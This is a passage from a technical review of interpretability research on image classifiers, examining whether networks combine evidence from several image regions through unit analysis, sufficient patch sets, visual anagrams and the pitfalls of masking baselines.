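The worked example assumes that an "eyes" unit detects only eyes. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the "eyes" unit also responded to headlights, a strong connection from it to the dog detector wouldn't show which of the two supplied the evidence. When two connected units each respond to five different things, the single weight between them could reflect any of 25 pairings.

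They also reported that the network spread its car feature over several units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves units because cars and dogs seldom appear together. If superposition is common, a combination of parts may have no unit of its own.

One response is to build explanations from something other than single units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that, in AlexNet, principal components (directions along which the units' outputs vary together) give more complete and understandable explanations than single units do. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) use experiments with people to compare single units with dictionary learning, which also describes activity by patterns across many units. Such patterns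 could still combine ears, nose and eyes, but a researcher then has to show that the network itself uses them.

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, gave a different answer in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that the car example was a mistake because no later unit reads the car feature back out of the dog units. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were after improvements to the network's design that kept its size and training data the same. Smaller versions had broader detectors, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of mixtures of unrelated things.

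Cammarata's essay is the most direct revision of the 2020 evidence for vision models, and it suggests that older designs are partly why units have several meanings. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Its result applies to retrained networks, so it doesn't make the units of an existing classifier easier to read. A unit can also be understandable without detecting a named part or needing several parts at once.

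Cammarata's better-known estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Both figures come from language models, so neither measures how image classifiers combine regions.

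### Hand-picked examples and hours of work

The best-known examples come from GoogLeNet, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses because its units seemed unusually meaningful. Olah and colleagues report that curve detectors also appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal. It also concerns simple features, so it doesn't show that those networks contain the same dog-head circuit.

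The examples also took a lot of work. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Fully explaining one picture could also take hours, because many detectors each have a small effect. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes grouping units and positions that are active together. This shortens the explanation but loses information, and each picture needs new groups.

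Recent work on vision models mostly tries to automate the search for circuits. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls manual analysis impractical for large models and looks for a separate circuit for each concept. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) connects concepts across layers in a graph to trace how the evidence for a particular picture develops. Automation lets researchers examine more than a few chosen circuits, but they still have to check that each label fits the unit and that the circuit matters.

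Single-purpose units would not necessarily make explanations short, either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons language models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token (a word or piece of a word) as the smallest.

### From detecting a combination to using it

A network may contain a unit that perfectly detects the combination of ears, nose and eyes, and still recognise a dog by its fur. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that a network uses whatever its units detect. They cite earlier findings that a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance for the task. But they also cite Bau and colleagues, who changed a network's behaviour by changing the outputs of interpretable units.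 Some detectors therefore do matter, and finding out which ones requires intervening on them.

*EXP-CAM* (2025) describes a similar test of whole circuits by Rajaram and colleagues, who extracted circuits for visual concepts automatically and showed that targeted edits could change the classifier's predictions. This goes further than reading the weights, but to show joint evidence, the edits would have to test the parts together as well as separately, as masking does.

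Switching a unit off can also have a misleadingly small effect. Hu and colleagues note that in language models, other components can partly compensate for the loss. Liu and colleagues found another reason in a small network trained on handwritten digits. One unit was highly active for pictures of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". It affected the score through 16,384 paths across the next two layers, and large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled.

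The method extends integrated gradients from pixels to whole paths from input to output. At each point between the baseline and the real picture, it multiplies the rates of change along a path's connections, and it adds up the results to get the path's value. As with integrated gradients, the values add up to the change in the score between the baseline and the picture. A search finds the strongest paths without calculating every one, and it worked on a network with about 10²⁸ paths.

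In the three-region dog example, with the rectifier formulas given earlier and a baseline that hides every region, each region has one path worth 3 under SUM, ALL and ANY ONE. Under ANY TWO, each region has two paths, worth 6 and −3, so the method reveals a conflict that the region's total of 3 doesn't show. Because the other three rules give identical path values, a researcher still has to read the weights and constants in the units along the paths to tell them apart.

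## How far real networks combine regions

Finding out how common joint evidence is in trained classifiers requires measurements over many pictures and several kinds of network, not just a few well-chosen pictures or units. Neither the additivity test nor the measurements behind the interaction bottleneck show how quickly a classifier's decision changes as the evidence for it is removed.

### Counting what survives

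*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, by Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), uses the first 5,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set to measure how far networks combine regions. The researchers divide each picture into a 7-by-7 grid and search for minimal sufficient sets of patches, which keep at least 90% of the full picture's probability. They cover the hidden patches with a blurred copy of the picture, and the results depend heavily on that choice. They then delete patches from each set one at a time until the probability drops below 50% of its original value, and count the smaller sets that stay at or above 50%.

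The table gives averages per picture for two older convolutional networks, for ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers), and for Swin-T (a transformer).

| Network | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Smaller sets that keep at least 80% | Smaller sets that keep at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
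| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if its confidence falls gradually as patches are removed, which produces a high count. They call it disjunctive if it has many small alternative sets of patches and its confidence falls quickly when a set loses a patch. A disjunctive network works roughly like an OR over sets, each of which is an AND of its patches. Transformers trained by distillation to imitate a convolutional network were more disjunctive than the same transformers trained without it. DeiT-S had 9.0 sets of 7.7 patches and a count of 2,408, while its distilled version had 10.2 sets of 5.8 patches and a count of 468. ConvNeXt-T fits neither description neatly because it has many small sets and also a high count.

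These are differences between averages. Jiang and colleagues note that all the networks use similar features in many pictures, and that any of them can behave either way on a particular picture.

### What a high count means

The word "compositional" can mislead. Jiang and colleagues use it for decisions that a network builds jointly from several patches, but a gradual fall in confidence is what additive evidence produces. On the dog, SUM and ALL have the same minimal sufficient set, but if the threshold for smaller sets is half the logit, the three pairs pass for SUM and no smaller set passes for ALL. A highly compositional network is therefore closer to SUM than to ALL, and Jiang and colleagues contrast "logical AND/ORs" with "a linear sum".

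Their threshold applies to the probability, however, which changes what the count measures. Suppose again that 999 other classes have logits of 0. The table compares SUM and ALL with two rules for nine regions. One is a larger SUM, in which each region adds 1. The other is PAIRS, in which a region adds nothing by itself and each visible pair adds 0.25. The percentages show how much of the full picture's probability remains.

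| Rule | Full logit | Logit with one region hidden | Logit with two hidden | Smaller sets that keep at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM, three regions | 9 | 6 (32%) | 3 (2%) | 0 |
| ALL, three regions | 9 | 0 (0.1%) | 0 (0.1%) | 0 |
| SUM, nine regions | 9 | 8 (84%) | 7 (59%) | 45 |
| PAIRS, nine regions | 9 | 7 (59%) | 5.25 (18%) | 9 |

Measured this way, SUM with three regions gets the same count as ALL, although its evidence is perfectly additive. Dividing the same total among nine regions raises the count to 45. A low count can therefore mean either that the regions depend on each other or that each contributes a lot. A high count rules out a strict AND, but it doesn't prove that the evidence is additive, because PAIRS gets a count of 9 from joint evidence alone.

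This may be why the older networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, have similar counts, even though Brendel and Bethge, using an additivity test, found more interaction in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16.

### Large sets and repeated counting

The number of smaller sets within a set also grows quickly with its size. A set of six patches contains 62 smaller sets, not counting the empty one, and a set of eight contains 254. Swin-T's sets are larger than ResNet50's on average, so size could explain part of its higher count.

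Size also affects the ConvNeXt-T average. Ten separate sets of six patches contain at most 620 smaller sets in total, but the average is 5,360. Pictures with unusually large sets could explain the gap. A set of 20 patches contains more than a million smaller sets. If one picture in a hundred had such a set and about half of its smaller sets passed, those pictures alone would produce the whole average.

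Counting the same set of patches more than once could also explain the reported average. Jiang and colleagues describe a tree in which each step deletes one patch, and they count its nodes. Deleting the ear and then the nose leaves the same patches as deleting the nose and then the ear, but the two orders lead to different nodes unless the program merges them. Without merging, a set that has lost four patches would appear 24 times, once for each order of deletion. A six-patch set would have up to 1,236 nodes below it, and ten such sets would have up to 12,360, more than enough to reach the average. The paper doesn't say whether the program merges duplicates.

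Jiang and colleagues trained each of several networks three times from different random starting points, and the main differences persisted. Swin-T's count was 6,349 with a standard deviation of 488, while that of a ResNet50 with a modern training recipe was 214 with a standard deviation of 68. The differences are therefore unlikely to be an accident of training. Retraining doesn't address the other problems, because the same few pictures could dominate the average every time. A fairer comparison would use sets of equal size, count each smaller set once, and report the median across pictures as well as the mean.

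Even so, the average size and number of sets can't fully explain the count. ResNet50-D, a newer version of ResNet50, averages 9.9 sets of 6.0 patches, almost the same as ConvNeXt-T, but its count is only 332. ConvNeXt-T's confidence must fall much less when patches are removed, unless it has many more pictures with very large sets.

### The effect of batch normalisation

Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with modified designs to find out what produced the high counts. They first narrowed the area that each layer can combine, using 3-by-3 filters in ConvNeXt-T and smaller attention windows in the first two stages of Swin-T. This lowered the counts by about 40%.

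They then changed the normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable. Batch normalisation rescales each channel (one feature map) separately, layer normalisation rescales all the channels together, and group normalisation rescales them in groups. The table shows how many smaller sets kept at least 50% of the probability.

| Network with narrower layers | Layer normalisation | Group normalisation | Batch normalisation |
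|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut both counts by 78%. For ConvNeXt-T, average set size doesn't confound this comparison, since both versions have 9.3 sets of about 6.5 patches. Accuracy changed by only half a percentage point in each network. The higher counts with group normalisation are harder to interpret, because those networks also have larger sets.

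A different measurement supports the same conclusion. The researchers revealed each picture gradually, starting with the areas a heatmap ranked highest, and scaled the average confidence so that 1 meant the confidence on full pictures. Most networks scored a little below 1 on their own heatmaps. The batch-normalised versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T scored 1.24 and 1.11, so they were often more confident on partly covered pictures than on complete ones.

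Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels dominate the decision because it does not rescale channels relative to each other. The strongest channels in the last block were much more dominant in the batch-normalised versions. But a few dominant channels could lower the count without any increase in interaction, just as SUM has a lower count with three large contributions than with nine small ones. The experiment is good evidence that normalisation changes how quickly confidence falls. Showing that it also changes how much regions interact would require comparing logits for pairs of regions.

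Normalisation isn't the only cause either, since distillation lowered the counts of transformers that kept layer normalisation.

### Rearranging the parts

Covering patches doesn't move the remaining ones, so none of these counts shows whether a network is sensitive to where the parts are. Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested this with silhouettes. They cut each one along a horizontal line, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. The data in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (Baker, 2022) label the three versions of the shapes "whole", "fragmented" and "Frankenstein". Baker and Elder concluded that the networks, unlike people, were insensitive to the change in configuration.

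Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences. Redundant evidence may also be a problem. If a network can recognise a bear from its head alone, flipping the lower half may not change its answer, even if rearranging the head would.

The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues avoid this because the same pieces have a different correct answer in each arrangement. For example, one set of 16 pieces can form either a wolf or an elephant. A diffusion model makes the pictures by turning random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise to remove for one animal in the first arrangement and for the other animal in the second. The program then moves the second estimate back to the first arrangement and combines the two, so the pieces gradually come to suit both animals.

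The original test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network must name both animals to pass a pair. A classifier that completely ignored the order of the pieces would give both pictures the same answer and never pass. Real networks can also tell the pictures apart by the seams where pieces meet, and by the cropping at the edges, which removes different parts of the pieces in each arrangement. BagNets could use both local clues, yet they scored close to chance.

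| Network | How it learned | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | class labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | unlabelled pictures | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures with captions | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 transformers have similar ImageNet accuracy, 76.4% for the one trained on labels and 75.0% for SigLIP. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. The usual measure of preference for shape over texture is also a poor guide, because three training methods that raise that preference had little or no effect on the anagram score.

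Doshi and colleagues also tested people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and picked one of nine animal icons. The best networks came close to the human score. The icons may have helped the participants. Burgert and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using outline icons that could steer people towards shape.

With only 72 pairs, each pair is worth 1.4 percentage points, but the ranking is stable. When Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the 86 networks' scores correlated at 0.99 with their original scores. A low score doesn't prove that a network is insensitive to the rearrangement, because it may respond by switching from one wrong answer to another. Doshi and colleagues found that even low-scoring networks could classify single anagram pictures, so the painting style is probably not the main obstacle.

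People and networks that tolerate scrambling may still be able to use arrangement. In the 6-by-6 shuffling test by Burgert and colleagues, people kept 76% of their accuracy, about the same as a CLIP transformer trained on captioned pictures, while the standard ResNet50 did badly. People and caption-trained transformers also do well on anagrams, so they can use arrangement when it matters and often manage without it when the pieces contain enough other clues.

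*Semantic Apertures* (2026) scrambled spatial structure by tile, by row and by column. In all 21 comparisons, the score for the target class was higher with the correct layout. But scrambling also changes local image statistics, and the paper cautions that the results don't isolate the effect of geometry. Anagrams control for this better because they reuse the same pieces.

### What makes a network sensitive to arrangement

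Doshi and colleagues credit training that makes a network relate local views to the whole. DINOv2, for example, learns to match its output for a small crop of an image to a second network's output for a larger view. SigLIP learns to match images with captions that describe the whole scene. The explanation is plausible, but these networks also learned from different image datasets than the label-trained ViT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

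The way a transformer represents position also matters. Self-attention alone treats patches as an unordered collection, so the network needs a signal for where each patch belongs. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each location. Versions that represent the offsets between patches did better, with 38.9% for one relative scheme and 51.4% for rotary position embeddings, which build the offsets into the attention calculation. All of these networks learned from class labels, so their results qualify the broader statement in *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) that supervised transformers fail the anagram test.

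Whether a network uses the arrangement of parts can also depend on its task. The exact position of the windows hardly helps to tell a house from a dog, but the spacing of the eyes and mouth helps to tell one person from another. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that face-recognition networks respond to changes in this spacing. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use arrangement when it helps with the task they are trained on.

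To see how DINOv2 uses arrangement, Doshi and colleagues restricted its attention in one block of layers at a time. When each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply, mainly when the restriction was in the middle blocks. Blocking only those nearby patches had little effect. Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range connections are both necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's performance. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

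But the two conditions remove very different numbers of connections. DINOv2 divides the picture into 256 patches, and only 13 lie within two steps of a patch in the middle, including the patch itself. Keeping only the connections between nearby patches removes 95% of all connections, while removing just those connections removes 5%. Nearby patches can also exchange information in the network's other blocks. A control that kept connections to 13 randomly chosen distant patches would show whether distance matters or just the number of connections.

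Comparisons of internal features, which don't involve removing anything, also suggest that the middle layers matter. In EVA-CLIP, a caption-trained transformer, two pictures made from the same pieces had similar features in the early layers. Past the midpoint, the features of pictures showing the same animal became more alike, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered more than sharing an animal throughout the network. *When Models See Wholes* adds that the successful networks keep position information into their deeper layers, and that distant patches change how each part is represented.

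### Three questions about parts

These experiments address three questions that researchers often merge: whether parts interact, whether several must be present, and whether their arrangement matters. Even in the dog example, the answers can differ. In the table, "several must be present" means that no single region keeps 90% of the logit. Two new rules depend on position. Under SUM IN PLACE, each part adds 3 only if it is in its usual place. Under FACE, the score is 9 if all three parts are visible and the eyes are above the nose, and 0 otherwise.

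| Rule | Do the parts interact? | Must several be present? | Does their arrangement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | No | Yes | No |
| ANY ONE | Yes | No | No |
| ALL | Yes | Yes | No |
| SUM IN PLACE | No | Yes | Yes |
| FACE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher can test whether two parts interact by measuring their pairwise difference in logits. This difference can change with the context, so the researcher needs to repeat the test with different surroundings visible.

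To show that several parts must be present, a researcher has to rule out every smaller set. On a 7-by-7 grid, proving that a decision needs at least three patches takes 1,225 runs, one for each patch and each pair. Proving that it needs at least six takes more than two million. A search for sufficient sets is much faster, but it can miss smaller sets, so it can only show that a certain number of patches is enough.

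A test of arrangement has to move parts while keeping them all intact and visible. An anagram does this, but a change in the answer could come from each piece's position in the picture or from the pieces' positions relative to each other. Moving the ears alone, the nose alone, and then both by the same amount would separate these possibilities. Under SUM IN PLACE, moving both lowers the score by 6, twice as much as moving one. If a network's confidence instead drops when either part moves alone and recovers when both move together, the network is using their relative position.

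## Whether masking reveals joint evidence or creates it

Apart from the anagrams and the studies of internal units, most evidence about how networks combine regions comes from pictures with parts covered. Such pictures are rare in training data. If a classifier's confidence drops when grey squares cover a dog's ears and nose, the classifier may have relied on those parts, or it may be reacting to the squares themselves.

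### What a cover adds

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that every way of removing evidence from an image also adds some. A green fill can suggest grass, which may raise the score of an animal often photographed on grass, such as a giraffe. A black fill can also add evidence. When Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, blacked out prairie grouse, ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse". The mask's outline can also reveal the class, since a mask in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses.

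Sharp edges are another source of false evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw unusually strong activity along the top edge of a masked square inside ResNet-50, probably because the abrupt change triggers edge-detecting filters. Suppose each exposed side of a covered square lowers the dog logit by 0.1, in addition to the evidence the square hides. Two squares that share a side have six exposed sides instead of eight, so covering both lowers the logit by 0.2 less than the sum of covering each alone. Their pairwise difference is +0.2, and they seem to reinforce each other even though their evidence is additive.

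Missing context can have a similar effect. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as "tumor". When they covered other parts of the scan, its prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They call the covered parts irrelevant, but the network might compare a tumour with the tissue around it, in which case the interaction is real.

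### An additive dog with a masking penalty

Suppose the three-region dog follows SUM, but covering two or more regions makes the picture look like a crossword puzzle and lowers the dog logit by 2.

| Visible dog regions | Evidence from the dog | Masking penalty | Masked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| None | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With the eyes visible, the pairwise difference for ears and nose is 9 − 6 − 6 + 1 = −2, so each seems to partly replace the other. With the eyes hidden, it is 6 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 2, so they seem to reinforce each other. The dividends are 3 for each region, 2 for each pair and −4 for the trio, even though the dog's regions don't interact.

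A second classifier has no masking penalty but adds a genuine bonus of 2 when at least two dog regions are visible. Its scores are 11, 8, 3 and 0, each 2 higher than in the table, so every contribution, pairwise difference and dividend is the same. No formula that compares these masked scores can distinguish the two classifiers. They can be distinguished by covering two patches of lawn, which lowers only the first classifier's score by 2.

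The first classifier still has to combine information about the covers across the picture. A BagNet couldn't produce this penalty for patches further apart than its window width. An interaction between distant regions therefore shows that the network relates those regions, but not that it relates the dog's parts.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use "missingness bias" to mean errors caused by the way a region is hidden. They removed 16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. The transformer ViT-S takes each patch as a separate input, called a token, so they dropped the tokens for the removed patches and needed no fill.

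When half the image was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even when only a quarter was hidden, the predictions that changed mostly had little relation to the image. Covering the least important patches first also changed its predictions quickly. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or predicted a related class. It was also much more stable than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out, though dropping them worked better.

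Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to give convolutional networks a similar ability to ignore hidden areas. The method carries the mask from layer to layer and fills a narrow border inside the hidden area with averages of neighbouring visible values to avoid a sharp edge. The table gives the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve as the number of hidden patches goes from none to all.

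| Way of hiding patches | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When patches were covered with black or grey, hiding random ones harmed predictions more than hiding the most important ones, which lost evidence can't explain. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares resembling a maze or crossword, while the important patches form a connected area. With layer masking, hiding the important patches does more harm, as expected, and ResNet-50 still had an accuracy above 70% with half the patches hidden at random.

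These results weaken the comparison of partial sets in ResNets and transformers. A ResNet's confidence may fall quickly because the covers themselves disrupt its predictions, even if those predictions don't depend on seeing the patches together. Jiang and colleagues used blurred covers, which Jain and colleagues found to reduce this bias in ResNets but not remove it.

### Five per cent of the pixels

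A mask can also leave a network confident when a person can see nothing recognisable. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues applied their backward search for sufficient sets to single pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures, replacing each removed pixel with the average value over all pictures. They stopped with 5% of the pixels left, about 51. Removing pixels one at a time from an ImageNet picture 224 pixels square would take over a billion runs of the network, so for ImageNet they ranked the pixels by the gradient of the class probability with respect to the mask, removed a batch, and repeated.

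The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on whole pictures. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced pictures averaged 19% accuracy. On ImageNet, Inception v3 stayed at least 90% confident when it was given an average of 9% of each picture's pixels, often ones near the border. In a picture of a traffic light, the sufficient pixels were in the sky. A new Inception v3 trained on only the selected 10% of each picture reached 71.4% top-1 accuracy on test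 pictures reduced in the same way, compared with 77.5% for the original on whole pictures.

Carter and colleagues argue that these patterns are real signals in the data, because new networks can learn them from training pictures and recognise them in test pictures. They conclude that border pixels are enough for both training and testing on ImageNet. They also distinguish the patterns from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a network, because the retained pixels are unchanged.

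The retraining result could also arise because the choice of pixels itself reveals the class to a new network. In both the training and test pictures, the search chose pixels to support the first network's prediction, which was right more than 92% of the time. Training on the pixels' positions alone, without their colours, would show how much this matters. Random selection avoids the problem, and the 50–54% accuracy in the last row is good evidence that even a few scattered pixels carry some real signal.

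The patterns also transferred poorly between networks trained on whole pictures. Pixels selected for one ResNet18 gave 94.8% accuracy on that network but only 25.8% on another ResNet18 trained from a different starting point. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many alternative patterns. But the search may also have found masks that provoke an unusual response in one network. Dabkowski and Gal describe a mask that stops a classifier recognising a tabby cat, though people can barely see the changes. A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient for a classification on a blank background even if the network does not rely on them in the photograph.

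### What insertion and deletion scores can certify

Insertion and deletion tests remain standard. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both but warns that they use inputs the model was not trained on. The usual summary is the area under the curve of scores as regions are added or removed. For the three-region dog, with scores joined by straight lines, the average height of the insertion curve is 4.5 under SUM, 1.5 under ALL, 7.5 under ANY ONE and 4.5 under ANY TWO. The deletion curve gives the same four numbers, so neither area distinguishes SUM from ANY TWO, even with a perfect baseline.

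The areas under the curves can also hide a change in which method is ahead. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), ordinary occlusion maps led on both curves for about the first 20% of the pixels. The new masks then overtook them and had the better areas overall.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the chosen regions remain, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when they are removed, so a large fall is good. Under ANY ONE, the ears alone pass sufficiency perfectly and fail comprehensiveness completely. Under ALL, the results are reversed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice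 of criterion has to depend on what the explanation is meant to establish.

The choice of baseline is another source of disagreement. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods using 11 baselines, and their ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the baseline. The paper proves that this can happen even for a linear classifier. Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and brightness 0.9, and another has weight 5 and brightness 0.2. Setting them to zero lowers the score by 1.8 and 1.0 respectively, so the first seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 1 and 2.5 respectively, so the second seems more important.

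Insertion rankings were more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the picture was still very unlike the training data. This is worrying because the test then gives higher scores to methods that quickly make the picture resemble that data.

A method can also score well by searching for what the test measures, as MoXI does, but this can improve its score on only one of the two tests. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, starting the search with a set found by TRACE raised ResNet-101's insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened its deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142.

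A high insertion score means that the network produces a high score when a group of regions is shown on a particular fill. It doesn't show that every region in the group is necessary, that the regions interact, or that the network relies on them when the rest of the picture is visible.

### Better ways to hide a region

Masking larger regions creates fewer edges and makes the picture look less like a crossword. Jain and colleagues found less missingness bias with very large patches, although ResNets still had problems with superpixels. The disadvantage is that a large region may contain both the ears and the nose, which hides any interaction between them.

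Blurring avoids sharp edges, and *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses it because blurred pictures stay closer to natural ones. But Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise fully blurred pictures, and Dabkowski and Gal note that blur removes little from a seashore or a mountain. Filling each region with its own average colour also leaves information behind. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that this hid less from the classifier than using a single colour for all regions, especially when the regions were small. Brendel and Bethge's additivity test used average colours, so it may have missed some interactions between small squares.

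Generated filler looks more natural, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a generator may redraw the dog's hidden snout. If it can restore every missing part as long as one dog region remains, a SUM classifier would score 9 until all three regions were hidden, just as an ANY ONE classifier would. Picard and colleagues found that filler from an inpainting model didn't resolve the conflict between removing information and keeping the picture natural. They propose a baseline computed for each network by searching for an image that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer at zero.

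Training a network on masked pictures makes them familiar to it. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches removed, it became much more stable, and tests could again distinguish its explanations from random ones. But such training also teaches a network to classify pictures from fewer parts. It could turn a classifier that needs ears, nose and eyes into one that needs only the ears, so the result may not apply to the original network.

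Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its logits, z, with a linear formula, Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the answers for masked pictures match those for whole pictures. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did. However, if b is the same for all masks, it cancels out of every pairwise difference. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each proportion of hidden patches. This could remove the penalty in the dog example, but not a penalty that depends on which squares touch. Because the correction aims to restore the original answer, it might also hide a real loss of evidence.

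Removing patches without a fill can also make them appear to hold joint evidence when they hold none. Suppose a logit is the average evidence from one dog patch worth 9 and two lawn patches worth 0, which is 3. Layer masking averages over only the visible area at the end of the network, so hiding one lawn patch raises the logit to 4.5, and hiding both raises it to 9. The pairwise difference for the two lawn patches is 3 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 9 = 3, although neither contains any evidence. Dropping tokens from a transformer can have a similar effect, because the attention weights on the remaining tokens still add up to one.

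Since every method has a weakness, a convincing check requires agreement between several fills that fail in different ways. Agreement between fill colours would not be enough, because they all leave the same outlines. Colours can also disagree. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, the most important patches for ResNet-50 agreed across colours hardly more than random selections would.

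### What survives a change of baseline

BagNet's accuracy and the anagram results don't depend on a baseline, because those tests use complete pictures. They show that adding up local evidence can be enough to classify many images correctly, and that some networks also use the arrangement of parts.

Masking results are least reliable when almost the whole image is hidden. Picard and colleagues found that, for most of the baselines they examined, the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the fill. The dividends of small groups and the low-order end of the interaction bottleneck depend entirely on such nearly empty images. Pairwise differences computed with only two small regions covered are safer, though the dog example shows that they can also mislead.

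The number of interactions is also uncertain because it depends on the baseline values. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learns these values using the number of "causal patterns", groups of inputs that act together. If a researcher picks the baseline that gives the fewest interactions, a low count is partly a result of that choice.

Differences between architectures are also hard to interpret. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) searched for small sufficient areas of a picture, filling the rest with a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of it. Areas found for the same network from different random starts overlapped by about 60%, but those for ViT-S and ConvNeXt-Tiny overlapped by only 13%, so random variation in the search does not explain the difference between the networks. But Trędowicz and colleagues caution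 that the areas are sufficient only together with the fill, so the two networks may differ partly in how they respond to the fill.

A controlled test could settle much of this. For each pair of dog regions, a researcher would measure the pairwise difference in logits using grey, blur, generated filler and pieces of unrelated photographs as masks. The researcher would then subtract the same measurement for pairs of background patches with the same size, shape and spacing. In the earlier example, the classifier with the masking penalty gives −2 for both kinds of pair, which leaves 0. The classifier with the genuine bonus gives −2 for the dog and 0 for the background, which leaves −2.

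This assumes that the background is irrelevant and that a mask has the same side effects wherever it is placed. Using computer-rendered animals would avoid both assumptions, because a researcher could render a dog without ears instead of masking the ears, and could include such dogs in the training images.

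## Whether the score of a part reflects that part alone

Part-based classifiers report a score for each part as they classify, so a reader can look up what a bird's beak contributed without masking any of the image. They compute that score from internal features at the beak's position, on the assumption that these features describe the beak. If the features also carry information about the wings or legs, the beak's score can contain joint evidence, even though the list of scores looks additive.

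### "This looks like that"

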